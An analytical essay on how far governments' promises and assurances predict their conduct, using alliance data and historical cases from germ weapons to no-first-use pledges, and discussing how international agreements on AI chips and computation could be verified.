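The low early figure came largely from counting allies as unreliable when they stayed out of wars their treaties did not require them to join. Some treaties oblige an ally only to consult or stay neutral, and others apply only to certain enemies or regions. Brett Ashley Leeds and colleagues read the treaties, left out wars that did not trigger the promise, and found that governments had kept their word about three quarters of the time.

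Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann used the same approach but included the years after 1945, when allies kept their promises far less often. Storm counts 59 tests of defence pacts before 1945 and 43 afterwards, and quotes a rate of 13.95%, which matches 6 promises kept out of the 43. If so, the overall rate of 41% means that allies kept about 36 of the 59 earlier promises, or 61%.

There are better explanations for the record after 1945 than a decline in governments' honesty, though that may also have happened. Only 19% of the defence pacts in force between 1945 and 2003 were tested, compared with 53% in the earlier period. Aggressors prefer to attack countries whose allies will probably stay out of the war, so the promises that are tested are less reliable than average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 out of 100 alliances are reliable, and that rivals attack 5% of the reliable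 ones and half of the unreliable ones. War would then test 4 reliable alliances and 10 unreliable ones, and a historian would find that allies kept their promises only 29% of the time.

The scoring of later cases also lowers the rate. Under these rules, the United States has kept none of its alliance promises since 1945, but only five cases count as tests. Two come from the 1969 "Football War" between El Salvador and Honduras. Both were American allies, so fighting for one would have meant fighting the other. Another is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when the United States escorted Taiwanese supply ships and sent Taiwan missiles but did not join the fighting. The treaty required the United States only to "act to meet the common danger" in line with its constitution. NATO's response to the attacks of September 11, 2001 does not count, because the attacker was not a state.

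Alliance promises would still be some evidence even if governments kept only 50% of them. Most states stay out of most wars, so a country that has promised to fight is far more likely to do so than one that has not. Some of that difference must come from the shared interests that led the countries to sign. Forecasters should also be careful about applying any of these rates to assurances, because keeping an assurance requires a government to refrain from something rather than to start fighting.

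The pattern of broken promises is probably more useful than the average. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that governments were more likely to break their promises if their power or how they made policy had changed since they signed. Major powers and non-democratic states were also more likely to break them. Nieman and Gibler dispute the finding about democracies, arguing that they only look more reliable because they tend to be in peaceful regions, where few of their promises are tested. Allies also do not always rely on a democracy's word. IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* notes that after Russia invaded Ukraine, Poland raised its military budget by 60% despite President Joe Biden's pledge to defend every inch of NATO territory.

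### Four statements and what followed

Four recent cases allow a closer comparison of what governments said with what they did. The cases are famous because the governments' actions eventually diverged from their words, so they can show what other evidence would have helped but not how often governments keep their word.

On September 25, 2015, Xi Jinping appeared with President Barack Obama at the White House, and their governments announced that neither would carry out or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets to benefit its own companies. Xi also said that day that China did not intend to "pursue militarization" of the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea where it was building artificial islands.

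China seems to have kept the first promise for a while. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, and the remaining hackers may have become harder to detect. By late 2018 American officials were saying China was violating the agreement, and prosecutors had charged two Chinese hackers with a long campaign that included stealing from companies.

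The other assurance failed sooner. When Xi spoke, satellite images already showed a runway about three kilometres long on one of the islands, enough for military aircraft. By the end of 2016 they showed anti-aircraft guns, and in 2018 American media reported that China had installed missiles on three of the islands. Chinese officials said the equipment was defensive and blamed American naval patrols for militarising the area.

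Incentives explain the difference better than Xi's honesty, which cannot explain it because he made both statements on the same day. Before the summit, American officials had signaled that they were preparing sanctions over the thefts but had threatened nothing comparable over the islands, which were also much more valuable to China's armed forces. By 2018 the two countries were in a trade war, and China had less American goodwill left to protect. The wording also mattered, because the agreement on theft described fairly precisely what neither government would do, whereas China could argue about what "militarization" meant.

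In January 2022, with about 100,000 Russian troops near Ukraine, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that Russia had no plans to attack. Russia invaded on February 24. Such denials were almost no evidence either way, because a government would make them whether it was planning an attack or bluffing. Russia's record was more informative. Russia had fought Georgia in 2008 and seized Crimea in 2014, when President Vladimir Putin at first denied that the soldiers there were Russian.

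Reasoning from incentives, however, misled some experienced observers. The head of the French armed forces, Thierry Burkhard, later said that French intelligence had not expected an invasion because conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost. That estimate was sound, but Putin evidently expected a quick victory. A forecaster has to judge incentives as the other government sees them, so much of the uncertainty about what its leaders think remains.

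In the Iran case, the US administration that made the promise probably meant it. Under the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the United States and other countries lifted sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the deal and restored US sanctions anyway.

The clearest warning that the United States might leave the Iran nuclear deal came from its domestic institutions. Obama did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty, and in March 2015, 47 Republican senators told Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Suppose a forecaster in 2015 gave a Republican a 45% chance of winning the next election, and thought a Republican president would have a 60% chance of leaving the deal and a Democrat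 a 5% chance. The chance of withdrawal would then be about 30%, however sincere Obama was. The same kind of calculation applies to any American promise about a new technology that depends only on a president's decision.

### Records made by weaker governments and other leaders

The main objection to relying on a government's record is Rosato's point about past acts, that the leaders may have changed since or the country may have been weaker then. Leeds's finding that changes in power and policymaking predict broken promises supports this objection, and the American withdrawal from the Iran deal fits it as well. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that rivals hold a country's record against its new leaders, but this does not mean the new leaders will behave like the old ones.

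A clean record is weaker evidence if the government had no chance to behave badly. Suppose that 90% of governments with limited aims would keep a clean record, but only 30% of those with expansive aims would if they were strong enough to act. The likelihood ratio is 3, which would raise a forecast of limited aims from 60% to 82%. If the expansive governments were too weak to act, 90% of them would keep a clean record too, and the ratio would be 1, leaving the forecast at 60%. A forecaster who thinks an expansive government was equally likely to have been strong or weak should use a ratio of 1.5, which raises the forecast only to 69%. China has not fought a major war since 1979, but for most of that time it faced a much stronger United States in the Pacific, so a discount like this seems right.

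The objection does not imply that rising powers always become aggressive. Legro (2007), in *What China Will Want*, criticises two common forecasts, that growing power will make China challenge the international order and that growing trade will make it content. Both extrapolate from a single trend. Legro argues that power and trade influence a government through the doctrines its leaders use to justify their policies and establish their authority. Events can discredit those doctrines, and a country's intentions change when its doctrine changes.

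American history fits this account. The United States had the world's largest economy by the end of the nineteenth century, but it stayed out of the League of Nations and did not join a lasting peacetime alliance with European states until 1949. A forecaster in 1935 who relied on its record would have predicted continued detachment, and one who relied on its power would already have been expecting American leadership for decades. The Second World War discredited the doctrine of detachment, and leaders who had been arguing for a different doctrine were ready to replace it.

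Legro's account makes forecasting harder, because nobody can know in advance which events will occur. But it suggests examining what a government has told its people its present policy will achieve, and what its critics at home propose to do if the policy fails. Much of that evidence is in speeches and official texts, so even an analyst who distrusts assurances has reason to read them.

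## The view that checks should replace trust

Advocates of verification think that rivals can often cooperate without knowing each other's intentions, as long as each can see a breach by the other in time to respond. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) makes this case for a pact on the most dangerous kinds of AI. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, doubts that Washington and Beijing will soon agree about surveillance, censorship or military AI, but thinks neither would benefit from losing control of an AI system. Holding back makes sense for each only if it is confident that the other is holding back too. Since no checks are perfect, Wagman would settle for making cheating risky enough, and its consequences serious enough, that both governments prefer to comply.

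Without checks, a government has only its rival's word. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, for example, had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it.

### When cheating would pay

A government tempted to cheat has to compare what it would gain if the breach succeeded with what it would lose if its rivals stopped it. Cheating pays if

(1 − chance of being stopped in time) × gain > chance of being stopped in time × loss

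Suppose a secret AI project needs 12 months to produce an advantage worth 100, and the government would lose 50 through sanctions and reduced trade if the project were discovered. The government can then expect to gain by cheating unless its rivals have at least a two-thirds chance of stopping the project in time. If inspectors have a 10% chance of finding the project each month, they will find it within the year 72% of the time, which is enough if the rivals can respond at once. But if the rivals need three months to respond, inspectors have to find the project within nine months, and the 61% chance of that is too low to deter cheating. The chance is also too low, at 47%, if the rivals can respond at once but the project needs only six months. If the project would produce a decisive strategic advantage worth 1,000, the rivals need a 95% chance of stopping it.

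Checks also reduce what a government risks by trusting its rival. In the earlier two-type game, an observer who would lose 99 from misplaced trust had to be 99% sure that the other government was restrained. If checks caught 90% of breaches early enough to prevent any loss, the observer would need to be about 91% sure. If they caught 99%, the observer would need to be only about 50% sure. So when a mistake could mean conquest, a government with good checks still needs a lot of trust, and only excellent checks come close to replacing it.

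Detecting a violation is useful only if a response follows. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), lists possible responses, including sanctions, export controls, cyber or military attacks, and breaking the agreement in return. Breaking the agreement helps only if the cheater's lead is still small enough to close. This is a good reason to set limits well short of the danger, as Wagman proposes. Under this proposal, governments would agree on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and slow specified kinds of development when those signs appeared.

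### Locating and counting chips

Most proposals start with the specialised chips that train and run advanced AI, because developers need thousands of them and they are harder to hide than code or data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech method in which each country declares its AI data centres and lists its chips in a shared register. Inspectors visit the data centres, check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removes the rest. They also track new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones.

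Inspectors can keep the work manageable by checking a random sample of the chips on a site's list. If 5% of the listed chips are missing, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 1% are missing, the inspectors need a sample of about 300 for the same chance, however many chips the site has.

The harder task is finding the millions of chips that companies sold before any register existed. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, intelligence and tips from staff. Some of this work may begin for other reasons. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine ways for the United States to check where exported chips are, who is using them and for what. They think governments could have these methods working in about a year and later use them to help monitor international agreements.

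### Matching declared computation to actual use

Knowing where a chip is does not show what it is used for. Baker and colleagues would require governments to declare how they use their large data centres, and identify four ways a government could cheat: lie about what a declared job was, declare a forbidden job and hope nobody noticed, run a secret job in a known data centre, or build a secret data centre.

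Inspectors could look for secret jobs by comparing the computing time available with the time the declared jobs needed. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its declared jobs account for only 6.3 million, the missing time is enough to run 1,250 chips all month. Power meters could show whether the chips were idle during that time.

Inspectors could catch lies about declared jobs by repeating parts of those jobs. The operator would save the code, the data and intermediate versions of the AI model, and the inspectors would rerun random segments to see whether the results matched. Even honest results can differ slightly, because chips round numbers and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. Baker and colleagues think that engineers can solve this, for example by using whole numbers. Finding a place to repeat the work is harder, since the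 code and models are among the most valuable secrets a government or company has. Baker and colleagues suggest a building with two layers of security. The inspectors would supply and guard the computers inside, while the inspected government would control the outer room and make sure that little more than a "pass" or "fail" got out.

Scher and Thiergart favour another method that needs no access to code. Chips training a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips answering written questions send very little. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and limit the connections between them. The groups could still answer questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. Operators could do this with minor changes to existing equipment. However, the limits might block legitimate work with images and video, and new training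 methods might get around them.

The chips themselves could also report what they are doing. Some already have "confidential computing", which lets two parties run an agreed test on secret data without either seeing the other's secrets. The UK's AI Security Institute, the company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted it, and Lawfare published an argument that this feature is probably good enough to begin verification. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions. Both views may be right, because a company that wants to show regulators its safety tests is a much weaker adversary than a state that can take its own chips apart.

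### Protecting staff who report breaches

A large violation would need many accomplices. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office guarded by inspectors. Every visit would last equally long, so that employers could not tell who had reported something. Employees would use a supervised computer to read what their employer had declared about their own work and say whether it was true. Whistleblowers could receive money and asylum.

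The United States has a precedent for relying on whistleblowers, whose tips contributed to about $2 billion in fines by the securities regulator in 2023. But they were reporting companies to their own government. Someone who reports a secret state project to foreigners may be committing treason, and the government can choose loyal staff, watch them closely and threaten their families. It will also need fewer staff as AI takes over more of the research.

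### What is ready and what needs years of work

In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long the main methods would take to develop, assuming governments made a serious effort.

| Method | Time needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and inspections | Under a year | Access to sites, and finding existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Under a year | Loyal or frightened staff |
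| Tamper-proof monitors added to existing chips | One to two years to develop, and about another to make and install | Both sides must trust the device |
| Chips that report their own location | Two to four years | Attackers may extract the secret keys that identify chips |
| Secure monitoring built into new AI chips | Three to five years | Manufacturers must redesign the chips |

Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford and other institutions, also found that countries could verify many agreements without speculative new technology. It concluded that they could check rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

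Little effort has gone into developing these checks so far. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading design for monitoring devices. They estimate that replacing four million AI chips because of a security flaw would cost about $120 billion.

### The joint US-Chinese paper

In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint US-Chinese paper by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026). It draws on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could verify together and the limits of doing so. It also considers how to turn broad goals into specific claims that inspectors can check. For example, governments could replace a promise to develop AI safely, which is too vague to check, with a promise not to train any model with more than a stated amount of computation.

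The paper discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, three approaches that could complement one another. Inspections presumably belong to the first, cryptographic evidence to the second and monitored hardware to the third. Shih and colleagues also want the two countries to develop methods through research that both trust, because each would otherwise suspect that a device designed by the other was for spying. The paper describes the methods as varying in maturity and calls for more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies. It doesn't commit either government, although the two are pursuing a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel, which Brookings discusses in *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*.

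### Hidden facilities and better algorithms

A government that cheats will do so where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations and 90% of secret computing jobs in known data centres, but only 40% of secret data centres, the government will build a secret data centre and face a 40% chance of being caught. Baker and colleagues therefore want several independent methods for detecting each kind of cheating. Three independent methods that each caught 40% of secret data centres would together catch 78%. But the methods may fail together, since a government that can keep its staff silent can also have them tamper with cameras.

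Opinions differ on how large a hidden site could be. Scher and Thiergart think searching for secret data centres might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but tracking the chips is more reliable. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses a lower figure, the equivalent of 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but acknowledges that this figure rests on a single analysis and that active concealment needs more study. A government could also spread the work over many small sites.

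Better algorithms make violations easier to hide every year. Suppose a dangerous system needs 50,000 chips today and the number halves each year. After three years it needs 6,250, which is below either threshold. Baker and colleagues conclude that limits on computation probably cannot prevent violations indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against systems that will later take much less computation to build.

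Governments could also try to slow progress in algorithms. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous research as well as large training runs. But research can be done on a whiteboard, so checking it would mean watching people more than machines. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to do this, and warns that others could misuse the methods and that publishing them could help people evade the restrictions.

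### Checking the machine or the government

Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart because they carried different warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will cause harm.

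Even a perfect test of the system would not show what its owner planned to do with it. The same model might help a government run its hospitals and plan a blockade. Inspectors could check whether rules about use were being followed only if they knew about every running copy. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably mean confining the model to a few closely guarded data centres. They also consider training AI systems to refuse to break treaties or launch a first strike. They estimate this would take "1–100? years", because nobody knows how to guarantee the behaviour of very advanced systems.

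Verification can therefore check mainly what governments are able to do. If an agreement stops every government from building an AI system that could overpower the others, rivals need to know much less about one another's intentions. If the agreement allows such systems and only requires safety tests, a government could pass every test and still use its AI to coerce its neighbours.

### Is accepting checks the most informative thing a government can say?

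In the earlier Bayesian example, accepting inspections had a likelihood ratio of 5, while an assurance had a ratio of 1.06. Accepting checks is probably more informative than anything else a government can say about a technology, but only if the checks cover the conduct in question and the government lets the inspectors in. A government risks nothing by offering inspections that a rival is sure to reject.

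A refusal to cooperate is harder to interpret. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can treat it as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. That is reasonable once a government has signed an agreement, but before then a restrained government might refuse for the sake of secrecy, as CSET recognised, or to avoid revealing which data centres an enemy should target.

Pressure to accept inspections also makes acceptance weaker evidence of what a government wants. Suppose that threatened sanctions lead 90% of governments with limited aims and 60% of those with expansive aims to let inspectors in. The likelihood ratio falls from 5 to 1.5, so acceptance raises the estimated probability of limited aims only from 60% to 69%. But the threat brings more of the dangerous governments under inspection.

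A government that is ahead may also accept checks because a freeze would preserve its lead. Its acceptance would show that it could tolerate the present balance of power, but not how it would behave if the balance moved against it. If its aims changed, it would have to expel the inspectors or start hiding things from them, and either might warn its rivals.

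## What governments said and did about earlier weapons

Secret information about a few past weapons programs has since come out through defectors, the files of fallen governments and, in Iraq, searches after the 2003 invasion. This makes it possible to compare what each government said with what its rivals believed and what was true. Some of the statements were about building a weapon and others about using it. Statements about use are usually easier to check, because a government can build a forbidden weapon in secret for decades, but victims will usually notice if it uses one.

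### Germ weapons: one promise kept and one broken

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon unexpectedly announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons. The country destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities to other work. Nixon's advisers had concluded that these weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and that American research might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

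Nixon's announcement was true, except that a CIA official kept a few grams of shellfish toxin against the president's orders. A Senate committee exposed this in 1975. But Soviet weapons scientists did not believe Nixon. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet programme who emigrated in 1992, later wrote that his side had assumed the Americans were only hiding their work more carefully. American intelligence had also fed Moscow false information about US germ weapons. Milton Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that this deception was counterproductive but did not influence what Moscow did next.

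Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological weapons altogether. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States and signed it in April 1972. It was then starting a massive expansion of a germ weapons programme that dated from the 1920s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. By Leitenberg's count, the programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities and a large testing site. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran some of these facilities, and a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat ran others.

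Western governments had suspicions but little proof. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Moscow blamed tainted meat. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and ordered an end to it. The encyclopedia article *Soviet biological weapons program* quotes Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas as writing that officials did not obey the order. Russia now says it has no such weapons, but NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* reports continuing Western doubts, which are hard to settle because ordinary drug and biotechnology laboratories could also serve a weapons programme.

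The treaty's wording gave no clue to which signatory would cheat. The British draft had provided for on-site inspections, but the final text left them out. This omission was not a reliable sign of Soviet bad faith, because the United States also agreed to it and kept its promise. A government could sign a treaty without inspections at little risk whether or not it intended to comply, so the likelihood ratio for signing, as evidence of intent, was close to 1.

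Reasoning from incentives would not have helped much either. Soviet leaders did not share Washington's view that nuclear weapons made biological weapons unnecessary. An American analyst who expected them to agree because they too had nuclear weapons would have been badly wrong.

### India's peaceful explosion

Indian governments had long said that their nuclear programme was for peaceful purposes. In a July 1972 telegram, the US State Department judged that India had no current plans for nuclear weapons and saw no evidence that it had decided to stage a "peaceful" test. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, who quotes the telegram in a 2015 conference paper, notes that India was already preparing a test. In May 1974 India set off a nuclear device under the Thar Desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion.

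The phrase was less absurd then than it sounds now, because both the United States and the Soviet Union had experimented with nuclear explosives for digging and mining. But Pakistan did not believe the description, and Canada, which had supplied the reactor that made the plutonium, ended its nuclear cooperation with India. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the scientists, said the test was "not all that peaceful". India tested again in 1998 and this time declared itself a nuclear power.

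India had not clearly broken its word, because it had used "peaceful" loosely enough to include an explosion. Its refusal to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 was a better clue to its intentions, since the treaty required countries without nuclear weapons to give up nuclear explosives for any purpose. The refusal showed that India wanted to keep the option of an explosion open, which its general assurance had left unclear. It did not prove that India wanted a bomb, because India also objected to the treaty letting five countries keep theirs. The "peaceful" label was not wholly misleading about policy, since India did not build usable weapons for more than a decade after the test.

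### Iraq's denials of 2002 and 2003

Iraq's denials before the 2003 invasion that it had banned weapons were mostly true, but few of its enemies believed them. In October 2002 an American intelligence estimate judged that Iraq had continued its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, and that if left unchecked it "probably will have a nuclear weapon during this decade". In December Iraq gave the United Nations a declaration of about 12,000 pages denying that it had any such weapons. The United States and its allies invaded the following March. In 2004 the American-led team searching the country reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had destroyed its chemical stocks at about that time, apart from some old shells. The team also concluded that Saddam Hussein hoped to resume weapons work once the sanctions on Iraq ended, and that he had wanted to keep Iran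 unsure about what weapons he had.

The disbelief had good grounds. Iraq had used gas against Iranian soldiers and its own Kurdish civilians in the 1980s, and until 1995 it had denied having a biological weapons programme. It had also destroyed many weapons in 1991 without inspectors present, so it could not later prove that they were gone. A forecaster who relied on Iraq's record could sensibly have concluded that it still had these weapons, and would have been wrong.

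Iraq's denials, like Russia's before the invasion of Ukraine, were worth almost nothing as evidence. But UN inspectors had returned in November 2002, and by March they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster was 90% sure that Iraq had an active programme, and that the inspectors had a 60% chance of finding such a programme in those months. Their failure to find one should have lowered the probability to 78%. A second failed search with the same chance of success would have lowered it to 59%. Washington went to war without waiting for further inspections, which could have given it more evidence but might not have prevented the war.

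### How observers judge a nuclear programme

Plants that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so a country's rivals have to guess why it builds them. Fuhrmann (2015), in *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, examined which evidence rivals seem to use. He studied 31 countries that had at least one plant for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium at some time between 1945 and 2000, excluding the years after a country openly tested a bomb. He assumed that neighbours and major powers would be more likely to threaten or attack such a country if they thought it was seeking nuclear weapons.

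Fuhrmann tested three signals that ought to carry a risk or burden for the country sending them. The first was a public statement by a leader or minister that the country would get the bomb, which thirteen countries had made and which invites sanctions or an attack. The second was ratifying the NPT, which exposes a country to inspections. The third was producing a lot of nuclear power, which gives a country a civilian reason to make fuel. He also looked at whether the leader had once been a rebel, since people might expect a former rebel to take risks and break rules.

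In a simple comparison, all four factors were associated with whether a country became a target. Countries were about twice as likely to become targets after announcing that they wanted nuclear weapons, and about 40% less likely if they had joined the treaty. But once Fuhrmann accounted for military power, distance, past disputes and other differences, he found no clear effect of any of the three signals. Countries led by a former rebel were still 67% more likely to become targets. That effect disappeared between established rivals, perhaps because they already assumed each other's intentions were hostile.

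Fuhrmann concluded that costly signals may work less well than many scholars assume, but his results are weaker evidence for this than they look. The margins of error are wide enough that joining the treaty could have cut the odds of a dispute by more than 40%, or announcing a bomb programme could have doubled them. He also measured threats and attacks rather than beliefs, and many disputes have nothing to do with nuclear plants. When he looked only at actual or seriously considered attacks on nuclear facilities, he had just 40 cases, counting each year separately, and his original rules excluded more than half of them.

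The finding about former rebels fits Yarhi-Milo's archival finding that leaders rely on their impression of the person they are dealing with. Doing so may be reasonable, since Fuhrmann cites earlier research, some of it his own, which found that former rebels were more aggressive in office on average. But it makes it hard for a former rebel who wants nuclear technology only for electricity to convince anyone of that.

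### The ban on poison gas

In June 1925 governments meeting in Geneva signed a protocol against using poison gas or germs in war. It did not forbid making or storing these weapons, and many countries reserved the right to use them in retaliation, so in practice it was a pledge not to use them first.

Italy ratified the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas in war, in 1928. It invaded Ethiopia in October 1935 and began using mustard gas there that December. Its aircraft dropped and sprayed the gas on soldiers and villagers, few of whom had any protection. Foreign doctors working for the Red Cross treated the burns, and in June 1936 the exiled emperor, Haile Selassie, described the attacks to the League of Nations. League members, who had already imposed limited sanctions on Italy for the invasion, lifted them the next month. The breach was public almost at once but had few consequences.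 Italy's Defence Ministry did not officially admit using the gas until 1996.

In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany assured one another that they would observe the Geneva Protocol's ban on using chemical weapons, but none of them relied on these assurances. Britain issued gas masks to tens of millions of civilians and in 1940 planned to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed on its beaches, which would have broken its promise. In 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to study a gas attack on Germany, and they advised against it. Meanwhile, Germany made thousands of tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent far deadlier than anything the Allies had. It never used tabun in battle, and the Allies discovered the stocks only in 1945.

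German leaders held back from using gas against Allied forces because they feared retaliation against their cities, and their experts wrongly told Hitler that the Allies probably had nerve agents too. Gas was also awkward for an army on the move, particularly one that depended on horses. Moral scruples can't explain the restraint, because the same government murdered millions of people in its camps, many of them with poison gas. Similarly, Japan used gas in China, whose army could not reply in kind, but largely held back against American forces after President Franklin Roosevelt threatened to retaliate.

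### The Soviet no-first-use pledge of 1982

In June 1982 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, read the UN General Assembly a pledge from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, not to use nuclear weapons first. Western governments mostly dismissed this as propaganda. They had some reason to, since the pledge embarrassed NATO, which planned to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war in Europe. The Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies had larger conventional forces, so they had less to lose from such a promise.

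When Germany reunified in 1990, the West German Defence Ministry acquired about 25,000 secret documents from the East German army. It published its findings in 1992, and an English version appeared in the *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (Békés and Kramer, 1992). In many exercises, the Warsaw Pact had practised using nuclear weapons, sometimes in reply to an attack and sometimes in a surprise first strike. In a 1980 exercise, one of the five army groups meant for the attack on Western Europe had 840 nuclear bombs and missiles. In a 1983 exercise, held after the Soviet Union had pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, troops were to reach the French border within 15 days. The Soviet marshal in command said that planning had to take the whole arsenal of weapons of mass destruction into account.

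The Wilson Center's *Secret Plan for Nuclear War in Europe* describes a 1964 Soviet war plan, found in Prague, that assumed NATO would strike first but then had both sides using nuclear weapons routinely. The National Security Archive (2005), introducing a collection of Warsaw Pact documents, describes a long-standing strategy of attacking Western Europe and using nuclear weapons first, apparently to forestall a NATO attack.

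The files don't quite show that the pledge was a lie. The 1964 plan and the most detailed evidence from the exercises predate it. For some time after 1981, the East German exercise papers contain no operational plans for using nuclear weapons, and such plans reappear only in 1988. Soviet commanders may have changed their planning, or the papers may be missing, since participants routinely destroyed exercise documents and the East Germans destroyed many more before reunification. The files also contain nothing about how Soviet leaders would have decided to use nuclear weapons. Former East German officials said that, outside the exercises, Moscow told its allies nothing about its real plans.

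The documents show that Soviet forces had prepared to strike first and kept the means to do it, but they don't show that Brezhnev intended to break his pledge. Western governments were still right to give the pledge little weight. Russia no longer had an incentive to make it once its conventional forces had shrunk and it needed nuclear weapons more, and it abandoned the pledge in 1993.

Moscow also misread NATO. According to the Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans*, spies obtained the alliance's real war plans, which were essentially defensive, but East German and Soviet leaders took them as cover for a coming first strike. Their fear peaked in 1983. The plans should have been far better evidence of NATO's intentions than a speech, because NATO had not written them to impress Moscow.

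The German Defence Ministry gave a less charitable account of the same years. It found that senior East German officers knew NATO was preparing to defend itself, but planners invented extra enemy forces, including 17 French divisions, to make a NATO attack look plausible. The two accounts may describe different people. Either way, a government that has told its army for decades that the enemy is about to attack will find it awkward to act on evidence to the contrary.

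### China's no-first-use pledge

When China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964, it promised never to use such weapons first, and it has repeated the promise ever since. In a report to an NPT conference in April 2026, it said that its forces normally keep a "moderate" level of alert, that the Central Military Commission would raise the level under a nuclear threat, and that China would strike back if it suffered a nuclear attack. Two months later, when asked about reports that the arsenal was growing, a Defence Ministry spokesperson repeated the pledge and called for an end to "unfounded speculations" (China Military Online, *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable*, 2026).

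American officials have been sceptical of China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. In 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, who commanded US nuclear forces, said that he could drive a truck through the policy. The Pentagon thinks that China would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if a conventional defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's hold on power. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows whether that is right, because China's files are closed. Outsiders can only compare the pledge with China's forces, training and military writings.

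China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has an estimated 620 today. Since 2020 it has also been building about 350 missile silos, more than Russia operates. But most of the warheads are still stored away from the missiles. Kristensen (2026) estimates that about 34 might have been on missiles in January 2026, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, searched commercial satellite images for evidence of the missiles that US intelligence says are already in the new silos. They found no evidence of widespread loading, although it could have happened when no satellite was overhead.

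China's practice of storing warheads apart from its missiles is better evidence of its intentions than anything its officials say, because it makes a surprise attack by China harder and leaves China's own force more exposed to one. But it is evidence mainly about peacetime, since China could move the warheads to the missiles in a crisis.

In *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, Cheng (2025) looked for five signs that China was abandoning its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Two were present to some degree, as some warheads seemed to be on missiles and some units were practising at higher alert. Cheng found no clear evidence of exercises that included first use, official statements that left out the pledge, or growing support in Chinese writings for dropping it. Chinese missile crews typically train on the assumption that an enemy has already used nuclear weapons, and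 sometimes practise in simulated radioactive contamination.

This is only partly reassuring, because a crew does much the same things whether it fires first or second, so training for retaliation also prepares it to strike first. China also seems to be moving towards a policy of launching its missiles when it detects an attack, before the enemy warheads land. In a 2021 drill, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of an evacuation. Reports did not say whether the unit had nuclear weapons. If China adopted this practice for its nuclear forces, a false alarm could lead it to break its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, even if it fully meant to keep that pledge.

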